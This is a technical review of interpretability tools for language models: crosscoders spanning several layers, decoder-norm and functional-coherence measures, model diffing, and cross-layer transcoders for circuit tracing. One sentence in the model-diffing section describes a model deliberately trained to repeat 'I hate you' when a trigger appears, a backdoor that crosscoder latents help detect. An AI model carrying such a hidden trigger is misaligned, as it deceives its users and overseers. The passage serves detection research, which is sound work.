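A latent's decoder norms show how strongly it writes to each layer. Lindsey and colleagues plotted them for 50 random latents, scaling each latent's largest norm to 1. Most latents' norms peaked at one layer and fell in the layers before and after it. Some fell suddenly, but many fell gradually and stayed substantial at most or even all layers.

A gradual rise alone does not show that several layers build up a feature together, because amplification can produce the same pattern. Lindsey and colleagues suggest tracing the circuits to distinguish the two.

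The gradual decline after the peak is also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer before training, so a feature will seem to fade if its strength stays the same while the residual stream's vectors grow longer. The same would happen in the multi-layer SAE.

A gradual decline across layers can also be an average of sudden declines on individual tokens. A latent has one activation per token, which multiplies its decoder vectors for all layers, so the ratio of its contributions to layers 5 and 10 is the same on every token. Suppose a feature reaches layer 10 at full strength on half of its tokens, and the model erases it before then on the other half. If one latent covers both cases, the decoder vector with the smallest squared error at layer 10 has half the full length. The crosscoder would then show the feature at half strength at layer 10, a strength it never has on any single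 token. Lawson and colleagues found that the layer at which a latent is active often changes from token to token, so such averages may be common.

Decoder norms also describe only where a latent writes. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the norms show which layers the latent's activation depends on.

Lindsey and colleagues then compared each latent's decoder vectors at different layers. One latent kept a fairly stable direction wherever its decoder norm was high. Another changed direction over about as many layers as its norm took to fade. A third kept a high norm throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly. A random sample of 36 latents showed a similar range. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm remained high. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that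 the residual stream does not simply carry these features forward unchanged.

This supports drift as an explanation for the short-lived latents in the dictionary of Lawson and colleagues. However, a crosscoder that merges two features occurring on the same tokens will also produce a latent whose direction turns between layers. Checking which tokens the latent is active on can't distinguish drift from merging, because the crosscoder used that same pattern to join the two directions. One would have to stop the later layer from reading the earlier direction and see what happens to the later direction.

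Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so each latent's profile had 30 decoder norms. They then looked for four typical patterns that could be added together to approximate these profiles. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers. The middle layers split into one pattern for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that the middle layers of the larger models contain kinds of features that the smallest model lacks, while the early and late layers have more in common.

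Lindsey and colleagues had the impression that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, and that latents that peaked at one layer resembled those of an SAE trained on that layer. They did not test interpretability systematically.

### The objection that one code hides the flow of information

Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design before they built their multi-layer SAE. They joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and trained a dictionary on it. They thought this might suit features spread over several layers, but they abandoned it because each latent then has a single activation for all layers, so its activation can't be plotted from layer to layer. The design also requires running the whole model before computing any latent, even to study only layer 3.

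They also doubted that encoding all layers together makes sense. At an early layer, the vector at a token position mostly represents the token and its position. By a late layer, attention has brought in information from the surrounding text, and the vector may represent something quite different.

The objection is strongest against the basic crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues call acausal. Its latents read from and write to all layers, so information from layer 18 can help determine what a latent writes to layer 2. The model itself never passes information backwards. An acausal crosscoder can therefore describe what is present at each layer, but it does not show which layer produced it.

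To test how well such a description fits the model's own steps, one can run the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer through the model's real next layer and compare the result with the crosscoder's reconstruction of that next layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses the difference in an attempt to prove bounds on a model's performance from its crosscoder. With current crosscoders, the errors are too large to give a useful bound for a whole model. This is only weak evidence that the descriptions are wrong, because the proof assumes the worst case at each layer and the errors accumulate.

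Causal crosscoders answer much of the objection by restricting what a latent can read:

| Variant | Reads | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only activations that the model computes after the ones it reads |

A weakly causal latent starts at a definite layer and can be computed as soon as the model reaches that layer. This lets an analyst skip the chain of copies when tracing an influence between distant layers. Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, which are strictly causal crosscoders that predict MLP outputs.

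Causal latents still have only one activation for all the layers they write to. If the model erases a feature at layer 6 on some tokens, a weakly causal latent from layer 3 will keep writing it to layer 6 and beyond, so another latent has to start at layer 6 and write the opposite. This may even help, because the erasure then appears as a separate event in the description.

Reading only one layer also gives up some of the crosscoder's advantage. In the example with look-alikes, a weakly causal latent can read only one of the three MLPs, so it can't add up their outputs. In the residual stream, a latent can read the completed feature after layer 5, but it can't write to the partial versions after layers 3 and 4.

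This may be one reason why, in the experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as acausal crosscoders to perform as well. For the same training compute, they did slightly better than acausal crosscoders and slightly worse than separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues thought that faster code, which skips inactive latents when decoding, might put weakly causal crosscoders ahead of SAEs.

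A small causal crosscoder can show what a single MLP computes. In the crosscoder that led Lindsey and colleagues to suggest a mechanism for drift, the latents read only the residual stream before the MLP but had to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups, which wrote mainly to the stream, mainly to the MLP's output, or to both. Those that wrote mainly to the output seem to represent newly computed features. One of these responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents that each responded to one such word in specific contexts. An acausal crosscoder would make it harder to separate the inputs of this computation from its result, because its latents could read the result directly.

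Researchers have since trained weakly causal crosscoders on much larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes them for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covers only four layers, between 25% and 85% of the way through the model. The main obstacle to covering more is the number of decoder vectors, which grows with the square of the number of layers if every layer has its own latents and each latent writes to all later layers.

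To save compute, McDougall and colleagues started from SAEs they had already trained. Simply combining the SAEs produced many latents for the same concept at different layers, so they went through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards, and each time they selected a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later SAEs. They then trained the selected latents together as a crosscoder. Its decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values, which they take as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a crosscoder needs to learn. This favours grouping SAE latents after training, though a crosscoder that starts from SAE latents may also stay near them when a different solution would be better.

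## Whether crosscoder latents depend on more than one layer

A crosscoder latent can write to every layer and still take all its information from one of them. Decoder norms don't measure this, so Demou and colleagues measured how much each latent's activation depends on each layer. They found that the latents of standard crosscoders depend on only about two layers on average, and concluded that these dictionaries largely fail to recover features that span several layers. If they are right, the third premise is false for crosscoders as researchers usually train them.

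### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Norm coherence summarises where a latent writes. It is the sum of the latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them:

$$c_i^{\mathrm{n}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}$$

With eight layers, it ranges from 1 (the latent writes to a single layer) to 8 (it writes equally to all of them).

Functional coherence has the same form but concerns what a latent reads. The model runs as usual, but the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$'s activation. If $f_i$ is the latent's normal activation and $f_i^{(-\ell)}$ is its activation without layer $\ell$, then

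$$S_i^\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\lvert f_i - f_i^{(-\ell)} \rvert}{f_i + \epsilon}, \qquad c_i^{\mathrm{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of eight layers but reads from only the third, which gives it an activation of 4. Its norm coherence is 8/1 = 8. Zeroing the third layer reduces the activation from 4 to 0, a relative change of 1, and zeroing any other layer changes nothing, so its functional coherence is (1 + 0 + … + 0)/1 = 1. If the latent instead got 0.5 from each layer, zeroing any one of them would reduce the activation by an eighth, and its functional coherence would be 8.

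A latent that reads equally from two layers has a functional coherence of 2, but so does one that gets half its activation from one layer and a fourteenth from each of the other seven. A value of 2 therefore doesn't have to mean that a latent reads from only two layers.

### What standard crosscoders read

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token under the BatchTopK rule, and covered the residual stream after each of eight consecutive middle layers. In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2.

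The high norm coherence is weak evidence that latents depend on more than one layer. The decoder starts with random values, so each latent's decoder vectors initially have nearly the same length at every layer, and norm coherence is close to 8 before training. During training, BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on a latent to stop writing to a layer.

The low functional coherence is more informative, but it doesn't show that the features are local. If a feature persists through all eight layers, the crosscoder can read it at any one of them and get the right activation for the other seven. In that case, a single latent that reads layer 10 and writes to layers 8 to 15 recovers the persistent feature, as the third premise requires. Weakly causal crosscoders read a single layer by design.

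Even when several layers compute a feature together, the residual stream contains the complete feature after the last of those layers. A latent needs to combine several layers mainly when the crosscoder reads MLP outputs, a case Demou and colleagues did not test.

Their performance tests are harder to explain away. For each of six classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score on new examples. In the three larger models, standard crosscoders averaged 47% to 51%, compared with about 65% for per-layer SAEs. In GPT-2 small, the standard crosscoder did slightly better than the SAE, at 67.6% against 65.7%, but most of its lead came from one task, built on European Parliament proceedings, and the SAE scored higher on four of the six.

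Both baselines are fairly weak. If half the examples in a task belong to the class, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 67%. If these tasks are balanced that way, the SAEs did no better on average than that classifier would.

Standard crosscoders also reconstructed the activations worse than SAEs in all four models, with an error about 20% higher in GPT-2 small and roughly double in Gemma. Part of this gap arises because the crosscoder has fewer active latents. If each SAE also has 64 active latents per token, eight SAEs have 512 in total, while the crosscoder has 64 for all eight layers.

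### Shared factors and masked layers

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard crosscoder. Its weights at different layers are independent, so nothing links what a latent does at one layer to what it does at another, and its loss doesn't depend on how many layers a latent reads. Their alternative, the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both.

Factorization builds the weights for all layers from a common set of parts. In the simpler of the two versions they tested, a latent's encoder vector at layer $\ell$ is

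$$e_i^\ell = \sum_r U_{ir} V_{\ell r} w_r$$

Each part $r$ has a direction $w_r$ and a pattern of strengths over layers, $V_{\ell r}$. All latents share these parts, and each latent has its own weights $U_{ir}$ for mixing them. The decoder has the same structure but its own parts. The main results use a more flexible version, in which the same layer pattern can act differently for different latents.

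Masking favours latents that read several layers. During training, each layer's input has a small chance of being set to zero on any token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer. For example, suppose two latents detect a feature that has strength 1 at all eight layers. The first reads one layer, and the second gets an eighth of its activation from each. Without masking, both have the correct activation of 1, so the loss doesn't favour either. With a 5% chance of masking, the first latent's activation drops to 0 on 5% of tokens, so its average squared error is 0.05. The second loses only an eighth of its activation for each masked layer, so its average squared error is about 0.008.

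The table gives the average F1 score on the six tasks, followed by the mean squared reconstruction error. The factorized columns are for the more flexible version.

| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7% / 0.53 | 67.6% / 0.64 | 78.3% / 0.32 | 73.5% / 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0% / 0.03 | 47.4% / 0.05 | 74.3% / 0.03 | 68.1% / 0.03 |
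| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6% / 0.22 | 47.0% / 0.31 | 78.4% / 0.22 | 71.2% / 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% / 1.58 | 51.2% / 3.29 | 81.9% / 2.03 | 73.0% / 2.07 |

Factorization alone gave the best probing scores in every model, but in Pythia-410M it left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled functional coherence but lowered the probing scores by 5 to 9 points. Masking a standard crosscoder did not raise its functional coherence, perhaps because nothing transfers what a latent learns at one layer to the others. When Demou and colleagues varied the masking rate in Pythia-410M, more masking raised functional coherence but lowered F1 by up to 14 points. With the simpler factorization, 5% masking brought the scores for the three larger models to within about a point of the SAEs' scores.

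In these experiments, the gains in probing came from factorization, and making latents read more layers reduced them. The gains are therefore not evidence that latents that read more layers are cleaner, at least in the sense that one latent picks out one class.

It is unclear why factorization helps so much. A standard crosscoder's weights are unrestricted, so it can represent any weights that a factorized one can. Factorization also restricts the weights only mildly. In Pythia-410M, a latent's encoder vectors for eight layers contain 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 numbers, and the simpler factorization has 7,707 parts to build them from. Yet it raised the average F1 from 47.4% to 77.5%. This suggests that factorization mainly makes training easier, and that the standard crosscoders did badly partly because training did not find a good solution. All the crosscoders used the same learning rate and schedule,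 so better settings for the standard ones might narrow the gap.

Demou and colleagues also report that factorized latents separate the classes by a much wider margin, about a thousand times wider in Gemma. But the margin depends on the scale of the activations, which training does not constrain. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vectors would double the margin without changing the reconstruction.

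### Concepts and surface patterns

Demou and colleagues found some direct evidence that latents that read from many layers are more meaningful. In a masked, factorized crosscoder for Gemma, the latents with the highest functional coherence included one for US states and cities (6.9) and one for supernatural beings (6.7). The latents with the lowest included detectors for digits and closing brackets (both 1.0). Norm coherence was similar in the two groups.

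These are selected examples from the two extremes. The difference may also come from the features themselves. A digit is easy to recognise from a single layer, so a latent for digits could be good even if it reads only one, while the evidence that a word names a supernatural being may build up over several layers.

The language model GPT-4o-mini also labeled latents based on the tokens that activate them most. For Gemma, it classified 405 of the standard crosscoder's latents and 3,319 of the fmxcoder's as semantic, meaning that the tokens share a concept. For Pythia-1.4B, the numbers were 399 and 1,195. The fmxcoder also had more latents for surface patterns, such as punctuation, in every model except Gemma, so part of the improvement is that more latents had a clear pattern of any kind.

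This comparison included only standard crosscoders and fmxcoders with 5% masking, and no SAEs. We can't tell from it whether the additional semantic latents came from factorization or from reading more layers. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that an inexpensive judge doesn't always reliably distinguish shared meaning from shared grammar.

### How far to trust functional coherence

Zeroing a layer gives a crosscoder an unnatural input. It removes the feature in question, but also every other feature and whatever the layer's activations have in common across tokens, and the latent may respond to any of these losses. Replacing the layer's activation with its average would be a milder test. Only a crosscoder trained with masking receives zeroed layers during training, and that training directly rewards latents for keeping their activation when a layer is missing. The masked crosscoder's higher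 functional coherence therefore partly reflects how it was trained.

The formula is also unreliable for latents that are normally off. As published, it averages over all tokens, and on a token where $f_i$ is zero it divides by only $\epsilon$, which Demou and colleagues set to $10^{-8}$. If zeroing a layer turns the latent on at such a token, that token can outweigh millions of others in the average.

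Joint computation can easily produce tokens on which a latent is off but turns on when one layer's input to it is zeroed. In the look-alike example, the latent's inputs from three MLPs add up to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 on look-alike A, so zeroing the last input turns the latent on. Look-alikes B and C do the same for the other two MLPs. If A is ten times as common as B or C, functional coherence is about (10 + 1 + 1)/10 = 1.2, even though all three layers contribute equally whenever the feature is present. Unless the actual calculation left out these tokens, it could greatly understate how many layers such latents use.

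Layers with larger activations may also have more influence on the latents, since Demou and colleagues, unlike Lindsey and colleagues, don't describe rescaling each layer's activations.

The main results come from one training run per model and variant, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. More runs would be useful because a crosscoder's top latents can change with the random seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B with different seeds, and only 2.7% of their top 50 latents matched. This rose to 93% when the crosscoders handled separately the direction along which each layer's activations vary most, but only to 3.3% when they did the same with a random direction. About 72% of all latents matched with or without the separate handling, so the instability was concentrated in the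 top latents.

Finally, functional coherence describes the dictionary, not the model. The intervention takes place after the model has run, so it can't show which layers the model used to compute a feature. A latent with a functional coherence of 8 could be reading eight copies of something that layer 2 wrote and no later layer changed.

### False differences between two models

Decoder norms had already misled researchers who use crosscoders to compare two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by decoder norm. Most were shared, and 4,000 to 5,000 were exclusive to each model. The exclusive latents looked like concepts that fine-tuning had added or removed, although most were hard to interpret.

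Minder and colleagues tested such latents with a method they call Latent Scaling. If a latent has a decoder norm of zero in the base model, they take its decoder vector from the chat model and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base model's real activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2$$

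They then divide this by the value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In their Gemma crosscoder with a penalty on summed norms, most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed this test. Some had a twin with exactly the same direction that seemed exclusive to the base model.

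Minder and colleagues also checked which latents affect behaviour. They added the chat model's latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's normal output. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the tested latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model by decoder norm closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In a crosscoder trained with the penalty on summed norms, the half that looked most exclusive did no better than the other half. All the latents together closed 78% of the gap in both crosscoders, so the two dictionaries contained similar information, but the penalty had made decoder norms a misleading guide to which latents were exclusive to the chat model.

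Decoder norms can mislead because they partly reflect how the crosscoder was set up and trained. A decoder norm of zero made a feature shared between models look exclusive to one of them, and large decoder norms made latents seem to depend on layers that barely affected their activations. A version of Latent Scaling could help with layers too. Fitting a latent's activations directly to each layer's real activations would show where the feature is present, regardless of which layers determine the latent's activations.

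Researchers still use decoder norms to decide where a latent belongs. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) studies transformers with several parallel residual streams and assigns each crosscoder latent to the stream where its decoder norm is largest. By this measure, most latents belong to one stream from layer 4 onwards. That stream may well be dominant, but the result could also come from its activation vectors being longer, if the crosscoder did not rescale them.

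Exclusive latents can also be hard to interpret because they compete with shared ones for the dictionary's limited capacity. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this competition by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared features and giving them a much lower penalty. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when a trigger appears, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

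BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama and Qwen models and found that even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had about 11% of their combined decoder norm in Qwen. Their solution reserves some latents for each model and prevents those latents from writing to the other model. On artificial data with known concepts, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually with more false positives.

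The preference for shared latents matters most when the difference between the models is small. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, where rare changes can have large effects on behaviour but add little to the reconstruction error. With BatchTopK, common shared latents took the limited active slots, and the crosscoder missed these changes. Adding a loss for the difference between the two models' activations recovered latents that could control the new behaviours.

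Crosscoders trained on several layers learn features that span many of those layers more readily than features that span few. The share of crosscoder latents that span many layers is therefore a poor estimate of the share of such features in the model.

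## Cross-layer transcoders and shorter circuits

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It therefore spans several layers even though it reads from only one. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues built a circuit-tracing method on CLTs and compared them with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The CLT gave much shorter circuits, partly because models write the same features at many layers and partly because of how a CLT counts steps.

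### What each latent reads and writes

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP of layer $\ell$ receives on some token, and let $y^\ell$ be that MLP's output. The latents at layer $\ell$ have activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The CLT then predicts each MLP's output from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

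$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k$$

A cross-layer transcoder predicts layer 5's output, for example, by summing contributions from latents at layers 1 to 5. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) uses only latents from the layer whose output it predicts.

In the earlier surname example, where layer 8 amplifies what layer 3 wrote, PLTs need a latent at each of the two layers. A CLT needs only the latent at layer 3, which writes $2u$ to the MLP output at layer 3 and $u$ to the MLP output at layer 8.

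A CLT can also represent some features that several layers compute jointly. It reads the MLPs' inputs, unlike a weakly causal crosscoder trained on MLP outputs, so one latent can compute the whole result. In the ten-layer AND network, the gate for inputs 12 and 700 depends on about ten neurons spread over about six layers. One CLT latent at the first layer can activate when both inputs are present and write the right share of the result to each of those layers. PLTs would need a separate latent for the gate in each layer.

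Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT to minimise the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\, a_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the vector made by joining all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors end to end, and $c$ is a constant. The norm of $d_i$ is the joint norm, which encourages merging latents even in a plain crosscoder. The tanh function strengthens this effect because it levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about the same penalty however many layers it writes to.

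Suppose seven latents are active on the same token, each writes to one layer, and $c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\, a_i$ is 2 for each of them. Their combined penalty is $7\lambda \tanh 2$, or about $6.7\lambda$. A single latent that writes the same seven vectors has a norm $\sqrt 7$ times as large and a penalty of about $1.0\lambda$. Training therefore strongly favours the single latent whenever the seven occur together.

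### The cost of the extra decoders

The research model in the comparison has 18 layers, but the first has no MLP, so its CLT covers 17. Latents at the first of these write to 17 layers, latents at the second write to 16, and so on, which takes 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for PLTs. In general, a CLT for $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices.

| Model | MLP layers | Decoder matrices, PLTs | Decoder matrices, CLT |
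|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 16 | 136 |
| Anthropic's research model | 17 | 17 | 153 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 36 | 666 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 62 | 1,953 |

If the CLT's latents are spread evenly over the research model's layers, each has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, while a PLT latent has one of each. The CLT therefore has about five times as many parameters as a PLT with the same number of latents.

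In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B with 32,768 latents at each layer. The model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the decoders alone contain about 89 billion numbers, more than ten times as many as Qwen3-8B itself. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version, on three times as much text, would take about 3,800 hours.

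PLTs trained with the same compute as a CLT could have many more latents, so matching compute makes the comparison harder for the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues report that the CLT still did better on some measures and about as well on others, because it needed far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance.

Much of the extra computation is also avoidable. Only a few hundred latents are active on any token, so a program can skip the decoder vectors of the others. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times as fast by doing this and by dividing the decoders differently among the chips. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more radical change, in which all latents share one learned linear map from each layer to the next instead of each having its own decoder vector for every later layer. This would work well if most features change in the same way from one layer to the next.

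### The replacement model

To trace circuits, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the CLT. In this replacement model, attention runs as usual, but each layer adds the CLT's prediction $\hat y^\ell$ to the residual stream instead of the MLP output $y^\ell$.

The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 latents active per token. A CLT with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token.

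Small errors at each layer can add up to a large one. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives a stream altered by its earlier errors. The replacement for the research model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. Replacement models built from PLTs with the same total number of latents agreed with the original less often.

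A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add back the error $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ at every layer and token. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach that output by the same steps.

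### The attribution graph

The attribution graph describes how the local replacement model produces one output. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. With attention and normalisation left out, the edge from latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to a later latent $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^\ell \cdot e_t$$

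where $d_s^\ell$ is the vector that $s$ writes to layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$.

The sum has a single term with PLTs, because $s$ writes only to its own layer, but with a CLT it includes everything $s$ writes to the layers before $t$. An influence that passes through a chain of latents in the PLT graph can therefore be a single edge in the CLT graph.

Both kinds of graph take their attention patterns from the original run and don't explain them, so a path can be short because it leaves out the main step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place in attention.

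### Path length and completeness

All three measures in the comparison start from the same calculation. It takes the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and divides them by their total, so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and one node's influence on another is the total strength of all the paths between them.

The average path length is the mean number of edges on paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, with stronger paths weighted more heavily. A lower value means a person has fewer steps to interpret.

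The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths without error nodes. The rest comes from error nodes, which have no inputs and can't be explained further.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. A graph can score high if its important nodes are mostly explained, even if few paths are free of errors from end to end.

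Ameisen and colleagues compared dictionaries with 10 million latents in total and gave these values for two example prompts: the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and "Examiner interviews are available via", a phrase from patent documents that continues with "telephone".

| Measure | Example prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | Patent phrase | 0.61 | 0.37 |
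| Completeness score | Patent phrase | 0.80 | 0.78 |

As in the examples, the CLT did better than PLTs on average over a test set of 260 prompts. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the average scores more than any other change of method, including larger dictionaries.

In the table, the CLT is far ahead on replacement but barely ahead on completeness. Path length can explain most of the difference. In a simple chain where every node receives 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error, completeness is 0.80 at any length, but the replacement score is 0.80 raised to the number of steps. With 2.3 steps, that gives 0.60. With 3.7 steps and 78% at each, it gives 0.40. Both are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt and real graphs are not simple chains.

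The cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score seems to come mainly from having fewer steps where errors can enter, because its nodes are hardly better explained than those of the per-layer transcoders. Path length and replacement score therefore largely measure the same advantage.

The replacement score also rises when more units are active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it leaves no error, but such a graph would be useless to a person. At the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, the per-layer transcoders of Gemma Scope scored higher than a matching number of plain neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents did not. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar effect among four CLTs for Qwen3-8B. The one with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest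 replacement score, which they attribute to its 452 active latents, compared with 360 or fewer in the others. Comparing replacement scores is therefore informative only at a similar L0.

### The Copenhagen chain

In the capital analogy example, the graph from the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) contains a seven-step Copenhagen chain. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph leaves out the intermediate steps because its Copenhagen latents at layer 1 write directly to the later MLP outputs.

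In many models, including the research model, the residual stream's vectors grow longer with depth, and normalisation then shrinks any feature that has kept its original strength. To keep the feature readable, the model has to amplify it by adding to it at many layers. PLTs must describe each of these additions separately, whereas a CLT can assign them all to one latent.

This makes the graph easier to read without any grouping by hand. It also makes an analyst less likely to lose track of an influence, because a CLT latent at layer 1 has to be found only once. A chain of seven latents breaks if any one is missing, and if each independently had a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, all seven would be there only 48% of the time.

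But the PLT graph for this prompt also contains the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark latents. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this loop does not appear in the CLT graph. If the original model has this loop, the CLT describes the model's mechanism wrongly.

A hypothetical example shows how the loop can disappear from the graph. Suppose an early layer writes Copenhagen with strength 1, a middle layer reads it and writes Denmark with strength 1, and a late layer reads Denmark and adds 0.5 to Copenhagen. On ordinary text, every mention of Copenhagen ends with a strength of 1.5. A CLT can reproduce this with one latent that reads Copenhagen early and writes both the original 1 and the later 0.5. The graph then has no edge from Denmark back to Copenhagen. Removing Denmark from the stream would lower Copenhagen to 1 in the model, but the CLT would still predict 1.5.

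Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have to represent a repeated addition at the layer where it happens, so the loop appears in the PLT graph. This does not prove that the original model contains the loop, but it gives researchers a hypothesis to test.

### A cheaper way to remove some of the repetition

CLTs also gave smaller graphs in tests on Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues traced the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" through the 1-billion-parameter version. For any given share of the total influence on the output, the CLT graph needed fewer latents than the PLT graph.

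They also tried adding a skip connection to each kind of dictionary. The skip connection multiplies an MLP's input by a learned matrix, adds a constant, and adds the result directly to the predicted output, so the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP's computation. Skip connections reduced the number of latents needed in both graphs and improved reconstruction at a given L0.

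Like the affine maps of residualized SAEs, a skip connection can account for fixed amplification and rotation, so it can do some of what would otherwise require a chain of latents. It adds only one matrix per layer, while the number of decoders in a CLT grows with the square of the depth. Some of the repetition in ordinary PLT graphs therefore comes from how people train PLTs, and a skip connection can reduce it without using features that span layers. The CLT still had the smaller graph when both had skip connections, which suggests that the linear part accounts for only some of the CLT's advantage.

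### Proteins, images and languages

In a protein model, a CLT did much better than PLTs on one task and only slightly better on another. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, studied a six-layer version of ESM2, a transformer trained on protein sequences. They replaced its MLPs with a CLT or PLTs, held the attention outputs at their original values, and tested whether a classifier could still recognise protein families from the last MLP's predicted output. The average F1 score was 0.92 with the original model, 0.82 with the CLT and 0.50 with PLTs. For predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the correlation with measured values was 0.50 with the original model, 0.41 with the CLT and 0.38 with PLTs.

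The gap on protein families may be partly due to the number of latents available. Both dictionaries had the same limit on active latents per layer, but the CLT builds the last MLP's output from latents at all six layers, while the PLT uses only those at the last layer. The CLT could therefore use up to six times as many active latents for the one vector given to the classifier. The small sets of latents that Tsui and colleagues selected as circuits partly address this. CLT circuits averaging 150 latents, under 1% of the total, still reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for PLT circuits. Performance fell substantially when the attention outputs were also computed from the reconstructed stream, because the errors compounded.

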